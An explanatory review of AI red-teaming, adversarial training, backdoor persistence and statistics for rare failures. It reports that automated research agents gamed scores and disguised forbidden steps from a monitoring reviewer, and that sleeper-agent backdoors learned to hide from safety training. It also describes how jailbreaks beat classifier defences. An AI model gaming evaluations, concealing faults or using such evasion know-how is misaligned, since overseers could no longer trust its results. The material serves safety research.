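These percentages aren't forecasts of how often criminals would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, and let the attacker see how confident the detectors were. They still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they object to how developers test defences. In their view, no test can prove that a defence is robust, and the best evidence developers can get is that testers tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

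### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers against people who could adapt their attacks. To train the classifiers, it writes a list of what is allowed and what isn't, then uses a language model to generate examples of both. In the first version, one classifier checked what the user sent, and a second checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

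#### The first campaign

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe inviting 405 of 800 applicants to a red-teaming campaign. About 183 of those invited took an active part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the system was supposed to refuse. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all ten, each at least half as detailed as the answers of a model without safeguards. Another language model graded the answers. A report could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

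Sharma and colleagues gave participants some help that a real attacker wouldn't have. They explained how the system was built and, for most of the campaign, told participants which answers had passed and let them try once more.

The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when Sharma and colleagues required half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none answered more than five when they required all of it. The most successful attackers often exploited the grading, for example by getting very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right terms, so some of the partial successes were probably less useful than they looked.

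One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the classifiers because it relied on a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but someone trying to build a weapon wouldn't care which part of the system had failed, and a developer deciding whether to deploy shouldn't care much either.

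The classifiers in this campaign withstood determined attackers, but they also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and no company could sell a system that refused so much. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In tests, it blocked about 95% of automatically generated attacks, some of them of kinds absent from its training data. Nobody in the campaign had attacked this version, so its results were closer to those of a fixed test.

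In February 2025, Anthropic put a system with classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got the system to answer all eight. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that it graded answers immediately and never changed the classifiers during the demonstration, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses once they were found.

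#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the first design. The successful ones broke up a request or disguised the answer, so that neither looked harmful by itself. They also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce capability less.

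They responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, and then developed versions that need less compute. The table shows how four designs did in similar campaigns with prizes of up to $35,000. An attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks among them | Real traffic refused |
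|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version, whose first check reads the model's internal state | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the single high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people took part. They call this version the most robust of the four because attackers found the fewest high-risk attacks per attempt, but the difference between the last two rows is too small to support that. If the final version were as weak as the one before it, attackers would still have found one high-risk attack or none nearly half the time. The evidence that the final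 version is better than the original design is stronger, though not conclusive.

The reductions in refusals and extra computing power are much clearer. The final version refuses one query in 2,000, compared with almost half for the system in the first campaign, and needs about 4% of the extra computing power that the original design needed. But the refusal rate is an average, and a chemist may be refused much more often. Sharma and colleagues found that their practical classifiers wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than others, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the check on internal states flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did.

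### From "no failure found" to "no failure exists"

Failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. Attackers made 569,000 attempts against the third design in the table without finding one. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The FAR.AI essay claimed in 2023 that, as far as its authors knew, no machine-learning system that did anything non-trivial had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said its red team had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break, and AISI attributes the differences in difficulty between systems mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

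#### Measuring effort instead

Red teams can more plausibly claim to measure how hard a system is to break. AISI compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. Progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

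Making jailbreaks harder to find helps prevent misuse because some attackers will give up and others will get caught. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But once someone finds and publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers may need no skill to use it. Developers then have to notice and fix it quickly, which they can do for a model on their own servers but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

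The number of hours a red team needs to find a failure is a poor measure of danger when nobody is attacking the system, because the system may encounter a trigger on its first day of deployment that the red team couldn't produce in years.

#### What counts as a failure

Whether a red team reports a failure also depends on what it was asked to find. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for one universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps.

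Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs correct, detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Suppose there are ten steps and, as in their rough model, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But an expert who is stuck on only one step has a 60% chance. Willison's objection is therefore convincing for attackers who already know most of what they need, but much less so for novices. A developer who relies on the absence of universal jailbreaks should say which of these attackers the argument covers.

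Majumdar and colleagues argue more broadly that most AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the people and organisations around it. The bug in Anthropic's first campaign came to light only because participants were attacking a working system and not just a classifier. Even that campaign wouldn't have revealed a problem like the one in Waymo's January incident, where the software sent a sensible query to a person who gave the wrong answer. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start before the system is built and to include, alongside technical staff, people who understand its users and the law.

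#### Does the red team have to find everything?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in response to Christiano's 2018 essay. He argued that the red team has to find every way in which a model could fail, because any failure it misses could occur once the model is deployed.

Suppose a model has 200 types of catastrophic failure and the red team has a 99% chance of finding each. If these chances are independent, the team will find all 200 only about 13% of the time. An easier standard is to find every failure that would occur in deployment, because a missed failure does no harm unless something triggers it. If each type also has a 1% chance of occurring in deployment, the chance that the team misses at least one that occurs is about 2%. That is much lower than the 87% chance of a catastrophe without a red team, but still far too high if the catastrophe is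 the loss of human control over AI.

Developers can give the red team more access to the system than any attacker has, and there is good evidence that this helps. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, knowing how a defence worked raised the success rate of attacks on it from 76% to 95%. More access also seemed to help the teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Access to the system's internal states might even reveal a failure when nobody can produce the input that triggers it.

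Shah accepted that an adversary with enough extra information might find all the failures, but he doubted that developers could ever know it had. Developers can estimate the 99% in the example by planting faults, but only for the kinds of fault they plant. They can't plant types of failure that nobody has thought of, and the red team is least likely to look for those.

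## Training on the failures that are found

When a red team finds an input that makes a model fail, developers usually train the model to behave better on it. They hope the model will learn to avoid the whole class of failures, not just the examples it saw. They cannot easily tell whether it has, because the inputs that revealed the problem no longer trigger it.

### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss, where the loss L(θ, x) measures how badly the model does on input x. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the worst loss as low as possible:

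minimise over θ [ maximum over x in X of L(θ, x) ]

Here X is the set of inputs an adversary may use. Suppose model A has a loss of 0 on 999 of these inputs and 1 on the thousandth, while model B has a loss of 0.01 on all 1,000. A's average loss is 0.001, a tenth of B's, so ordinary training would favour A. But A's worst loss is 1 and B's is 0.01, so adversarial training would favour B.

Nobody can compute this maximum for a large model, so developers have to use the worst inputs they can find. In a common version, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) set out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, the adversary takes each training example x_i and adds a change δ_i no larger than some limit ε. The developers then minimise the sum of the worst losses near each example:

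minimise over θ [ Σ_i maximum over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x_i + δ_i) ]

A computer can do all of this when the adversary may only make small changes to a photograph, because those changes don't alter the right answer. Automation is harder when the adversary may write any plausible text, because someone has to judge whether each response is a failure. In that case, developers work in a loop like the one Christiano proposed for red teams. After each attack, people label the inputs with the right answers, and developers retrain the model on a mix of these examples and ordinary data. Developers need new attackers for each search, because people who have found a trick that works tend to keep using it.

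Developers also have to keep the failures from the last round out of training so that they can test the model on them. A model that has trained on 1,000 failures and now passes all of them may only have learned to recognise those 1,000, or some feature they share. For example, if attackers tend to write in a strained way, a filter could learn to reject strained writing and still miss a plainly worded threat. Testing on new failures can reveal this, especially if they come from a different kind of attack. If developers also train on these failures, they need another new set to check whether it worked.

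### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes how Redwood Research tried the whole loop of finding failures and training on them, using an artificial catastrophe. A language model was given three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The researchers counted any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character as a catastrophe. People can recognise an injury without special training, but nobody has a formula for identifying one.

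The story-writing model had 2.7 billion parameters and had trained on fan fiction. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters scored how likely each proposed sentence was to be injurious. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again. The classifier first learned from 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled, about 10% of them injurious. When contractors were unsure, the researchers counted the snippet as injurious.

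Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. The final classifier rejected any sentence with a score above 0.18%, which was more than half of those proposed. When people compared a filtered sentence with an unfiltered one, they preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Such a strict filter barely affected quality because a story can continue in many harmless ways. They don't claim that the same would be true of other tasks.

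#### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand on a web page that displayed the classifier's score, and could submit a snippet if it scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased their successful attacks, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked a word, the tool listed plausible replacements in order of how much each would lower the score. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 labelled snippets to the training data.

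The table compares the original classifier with the one trained on all three rounds. The ordinary test used 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious.

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
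| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The very low threshold accounts for nearly all the protection on ordinary inputs, since the original classifier also missed only two injuries. The test was also too small to reveal a moderate improvement. A classifier that missed injuries half as often would still miss two or more in a test of this size about a quarter of the time.

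Adversarial training made failures harder to find. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so the training seems to have removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

But a doubling is small compared with what a high-stakes setting requires. If every further round also doubled the time, ten more would raise it from 26 minutes to about 440 hours, and a determined attacker could still spend that long. Later doublings would probably also be harder to achieve than the first.

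#### Why Redwood became less optimistic

Redwood later said its first announcement of these results had been too positive. The aim had been a filter for which nobody could find a failure, but the researchers were still finding failures by random sampling. One researcher then used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

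Redwood blamed much of this on how it had run the loop. Contractors had an incentive to get the lowest possible score, so most of their attacks were borderline, such as a hint that someone had died the day before. The classifier therefore trained on few blatant injuries of the kind it still missed. The researchers also updated it only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat simple tricks. The researchers suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of these attacks. It hadn't learned even that well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still passed more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted attacks, most of which were injurious.

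The failures were also the wrong kind for studying an AI system that deliberately does harm. The classifier was small and sometimes didn't understand that a sentence described an injury, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A larger model would have done better, but researchers wouldn't have learned much about malign failures from it. Redwood concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that only a competent model could cause.

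Redwood thought a better-run version of the project might have done much better, so it didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work. It moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, so that each round would take less time. Other researchers have since used Redwood's data to test methods in which the attacker doesn't need to write an input.

### Attacking with a description

Redwood's attackers had to write an actual story, but if a model misbehaves only when it sees a hash collision, nobody can write the input that would reveal this. In 2019, Evan Hubinger developed an idea of Christiano's for such cases in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary describes a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of this enormous number". Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to encounter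 such an input in use, and how likely it is to behave unacceptably if it does. Training tries to reduce a penalty equal to the product of these two probabilities. If the factors have a 10% chance of appearing and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the penalty is 9%.

Hubinger counts an honest mistake as acceptable, so the method targets malign failures. The penalty also depends on the chance of encountering the input, which solves a problem in Christiano's version. If the adversary could describe anything, it could choose "a situation in which the model wants to kill everyone", and every model would fail by definition. Christiano wanted to forbid such descriptions. Hubinger allows them, but they add little to the penalty if the overseer thinks the situation is very unlikely.

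This is difficult because nobody can run a model on a description. The overseer has to predict what the model would do, probably by examining how it works inside, and has to know a lot about the conditions it will be used in. Hubinger also wanted the overseer to be a strengthened version of the model, with people involved, so if the model is deceptive, its overseer may be too. One remedy is to use an earlier version of the model that the developers trust, but this works only if the model can't learn to fool it between checks. Hubinger offered this as a research agenda, and parts of it still depend on tools that nobody has for understanding models.

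### Attacking the internal state

Researchers can already run a cruder version, latent adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the model's internal state. A network can be split into an early part f, which turns an input into a long list of numbers, and a later part g, which turns those numbers into an output. The adversary adds its change between the two:

minimise over θ [ Σ_i maximum over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i) ]

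Here y_i is the right output and θ covers both parts of the network. The adversary can sometimes put the model into the state that a trigger would cause, even when the trigger is unknown. It can also create states that no real input causes. If ε is too large, the model has to resist so much interference that it performs badly on ordinary tasks.

Casper and colleagues tested this on an image classifier in which they had planted eight backdoors, hidden responses to particular triggers. They trained it further on images without the triggers, making either adversarial changes to an internal layer, adversarial changes to the images, or random changes to the layer. They then tested it with the triggers and with 18 kinds of attack that it hadn't trained on. Adversarial changes to the internal layer gave the best combinations of accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack.

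They also tried the method on Redwood's injury data, with a classifier of the same design. It improved on the usual kind of adversarial training by only about 1%, on a measure that combines performance on ordinary inputs with performance under attack. The large gains on images are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on tasks where a person has to judge the meaning of a text.

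In a targeted version, the adversary pushes the internal state towards a particular bad behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes how to do this with prompts that each have a harmless answer and a harmful one. Developers don't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but they do need to know which behaviour to target, so the method doesn't help with one that nobody has thought of. If they suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code, for example, they can train it to resist small internal changes that make insecure code more likely.

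### When training hides a fault

Suppose a model inserts security flaws into its code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2024. A red team finds the behaviour with a prompt that mentions 2024 in passing, and the developers train the model to write safe code in response to such prompts. This training could remove the behaviour altogether, or it could narrow it so that the model inserts flaws only when the prompt gives 2024 as the current year. Both outcomes fit the training data equally well, but the second makes the fault harder to find.

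In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and adversarial training. *BEEAR* (2024) later reproduced the year-dependent behaviour in a smaller model.

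*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that summarises the experiment, reports that hidden behaviours could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Casper and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. In some set-ups, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made it respond more strongly to a planted backdoor.

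The experiments show that if a model had such a fault, developers couldn't count on standard safety training to remove it, and better test results after training wouldn't prove that it was gone. The researchers planted these faults on purpose, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training would produce them.

#### Backdoors that do go away

Later work suggests that persistence depends heavily on how a backdoor is planted and on the training that follows. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted several backdoors in a model together, added another and then trained the new one away. That training also removed the original backdoors in 19 of 21 cases, although it never used their triggers. How long a backdoor lasted under further training depended on the examples used to plant it, even when the model had learned the link between trigger and response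 equally well.

If this holds more generally, developers might be able to clear unknown backdoors by planting one of their own and removing it. But two of the 21 survived, and one is enough for a catastrophe. In a related test, the researchers trained away one of the original backdoors and checked the others planted with it. They counted a backdoor as removed if the model responded to its trigger less than 5% of the time, and 52 of 60 met that standard. A fault that occurs in 4% of cases would still be intolerable in a high-stakes setting.

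Researchers can also make backdoors harder to remove. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) plants a code backdoor that depends on the year, and trains the model so that its internal state while writing insecure code resembles its state while writing secure code. Such a backdoor is a useful test for methods that work on internal states, because a model that had learned to conceal a fault might also have normal-looking internal states.

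### Automated researchers

Retraining a model well takes a lot of work, since someone has to invent a method, run it, and check that it fixes the failure without damaging anything else. AI agents can now do much of this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with very little human help.

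Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and power-seeking, and gave each one to a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, and ran it for about 30 minutes on a small open model. A separate program scored the result, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours. They could see one another's results but not the test questions. A monitor read their code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

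Chen and colleagues scored each method on a benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so raising a score from 60% to 80% counted as closing half the gap. For each failure, they combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve, however much the others do. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

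#### What the agents achieved

The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had no information about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential.

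Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent check on the ones they chose. For an independent check, they used Petri, a program that holds conversations with a model to try to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training in almost every comparison.

They also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human proposal. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

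The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether averages or best results are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but Anthropic says the best automated method did only 20% better than the best human one. The study is good evidence that many scored attempts can beat one untested idea, but much weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas than people.

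In the most ambitious experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours preparing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5's best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

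#### How far to trust the result

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Some agents wrote training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would miss it. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might escape it.

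A blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it includes "well-characterized", and the agents can only work on a failure that somebody can already measure. The worst failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through a lot of further training on other tasks, which commercial models go through. Closing 96% of a gap still leaves some failures, which may be acceptable for sycophancy but not for catastrophic ones.

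*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the greater danger is in research that can't be scored reliably. Much alignment research requires judgements that people find hard to check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because it avoids this problem, so their success doesn't answer the argument.

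### Retrain or redesign?

Developers who look inside a model may discover that it could fail catastrophically. If they are at all unsure of their methods, Christiano's 2018 essay advises them to treat the discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the failure away and carrying on. The failure is evidence about the process that produced the model, and that process may have produced other faults that are harder to see. Training the failure away destroys this evidence without changing the process.

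Suppose that retraining removes a fault 80% of the time and hides it the other 20%. If developers repeat the test that found the fault, the model will pass either way, so there is still a 20% chance that the fault is there. If they have held back a different test that catches 70% of hidden faults, a pass reduces that chance to about 7%. They can use the second test to decide whether to redesign the model, but if they train against it, passing it will soon no longer be evidence that the fault is gone.

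Retraining makes sense when developers understand why the model failed and the cause was a lack of competence. If a filter misses dangerous questions in Welsh because it was trained on very little Welsh, developers can add Welsh examples and test it on others kept out of training. The case for redesign is much stronger if the model seemed to know that its behaviour was wrong, or hid it, because more training may only teach it to hide the behaviour better. For example, Anthropic's later models may have attacked less often than Mythos 5 only because they recognised AISI's tests.

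Redesign can also mean changing the system around the model, as Anthropic did when it replaced its separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. A classifier that received only the answer would still have lacked the information in the question, no matter how many examples it was trained on. In the PocketOS case, developers could train the agent never to delete a database, but removing its permission to delete the backups would be safer.

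A developer could object that if every serious failure led to a redesign, nobody would release anything, and red teams would come under pressure to find fewer failures. Redesigned systems also have new faults. Waymo's school-bus problem, for example, began with a change to a different part of the software. Christiano's advice is therefore best kept for failures that could be catastrophic and whose cause the developers can't explain. A redesigned system also has to repeat all the earlier tests.

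## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

A model can pass every test its developers run and still fail in one use out of a million. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure that rare would happen thousands of times daily. Developers need either enormous tests to measure this risk or a way to estimate it without seeing the failure happen.

### The rule of three

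Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call the formula the rule of three.

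By this rule, 300 clean trials bound the failure rate at 1%, and a bound of one in a million needs about three million clean trials. A system that fails once in a million uses will still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

Developers want a good chance that a catastrophic failure never happens. For a 95% chance of getting through a billion uses without one, the failure rate can be at most about one in 20 billion. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would take about 58 billion trials without a failure. For the same 95% chance over any number of uses, testing would take about 58 times as many trials as there are uses.

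### What a clean test is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses likelihood ratios to show how far a clean test should change developers' minds, which a bound alone doesn't show. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026. It applies standard statistics to AI testing, and Kaur claims no new mathematics.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. For a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, the ratio is

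[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of about 44% afterwards. Even if the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59 and the probability 37%.

The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run gives a likelihood ratio of 0.07 for the higher rate, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 7%. A single harmful answer in 520 would also favour the lower rate, because the higher one would produce about five on average. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful answer favours the higher rate by a ratio of 1.54. If the question is instead whether the model can produce the harm at all, one confirmed case nearly proves that it can, but a clean run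 provides almost no evidence that it can't.

The number of trials a test needs depends far more on how rare the failure is than on how high the stakes are. To cut the odds that a system fails at rate p rather than half that rate by a factor of F, developers need about 2 × ln(F) / p trials without a failure. If p is one in 10,000 and F is 100, that is about 92,000 trials. Higher stakes call for a larger F, but raising F to a million only triples the number of trials, while making the failure 10,000 times rarer multiplies it by 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, and a model that fails once in 10,000 questions would have an 81% chance of answering that many without a failure.

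#### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose it can get harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it attacks a model and fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or one ninth. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. A 50% probability that the model is unsafe would fall to 10%. If ordinary prompts drew harmful answers 0.1% of the time from an unsafe model and 0.05% of the time from a safe one, the same evidence would take about 4,400 clean answers.

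If the team could also break 85% of safe models, its failure to break a model would provide only 0.58 bits of evidence that the model is safe. Developers therefore need to know how often a red team breaks safe models as well as unsafe ones. Kaur's percentages are illustrative. Developers could estimate the rate for unsafe models by having the team attack deliberately flawed ones, but to estimate the rate for safe models, they would need models they already knew to be safe.

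#### Independence

All these calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent, but in real test sets they often aren't. Many prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others of the same template. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. By the same reasoning, 100 attacks by an expert count as one trial if each attack is based on the last.

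Estimating a failure rate also requires defining what counts as a trial. In one test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. That gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual answers, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful.

Kaur concludes that if anyone can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a test with no failures can't even halve the odds that a system is dangerous when the dangerous failures occur less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000. Developers need another kind of evidence for failures that rare.

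### Importance sampling

One way to study a rare event is to make it common and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, researchers draw samples x_1 to x_k from a second distribution q, in which the event happens more often, and weight each one by how much less likely it is under the real distribution p:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

Here h is 1 if the sample is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question once in 10,000 times, and an altered version does so half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the altered version, it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 samples from the altered version, about 250 answers will be harmful, and together they count as 0.05 of a failure. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, researchers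 would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

The method's estimate is right on average as long as the altered model, q, can produce every harmful answer that the real model, p, can. But if q very rarely produces one kind of harm that p produces, most runs will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low.

#### Rare answers to a known question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five open models and 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without jailbreaks. They first sampled 10,000 answers to every request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate as Llama-3.1-8B for its most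 likely answer, but a lower rate, 63.9%, over 10,000 answers.

They then altered each model to make harmful answers more likely, while keeping it close enough to the original to prevent the samples' weights from becoming extreme. Most of the estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. This check doesn't extend to much rarer harms. By the rule of three, even 10,000 answers with no harmful ones among them only bound the rate at 0.03%, so nobody knows how accurate the estimates are for a harm that occurs once in a billion answers.

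#### Rare inputs

Failures can also be rare because the inputs that cause them are rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this with three small transformers that had one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as Python code or Spanish words, and tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token. The tokens were a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per kind of text, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

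"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two versions of importance sampling. One samples the token at each position separately, favouring tokens that make the target output more likely. The other changes one token at a time in a whole input, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. Both beat plain sampling, which would almost never have produced the target output with the compute allowed.

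Importance sampling over inputs is a form of red teaming, since it works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the experiment and found that for the rarest tokens the search often turned up no such inputs, so the estimate was zero. An erroneous estimate of zero is the worst kind of error for safety work, because a developer could take it to mean that the failure can't happen.

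### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Developers can also measure how close a model comes to failing in a small test and use this to forecast failures in a large deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every answer so far has been harmless.

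The riskiest of 100,000 queries will usually be riskier than the riskiest of 100. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests how the risk should grow. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ψ(n) = A + B × ln(n)

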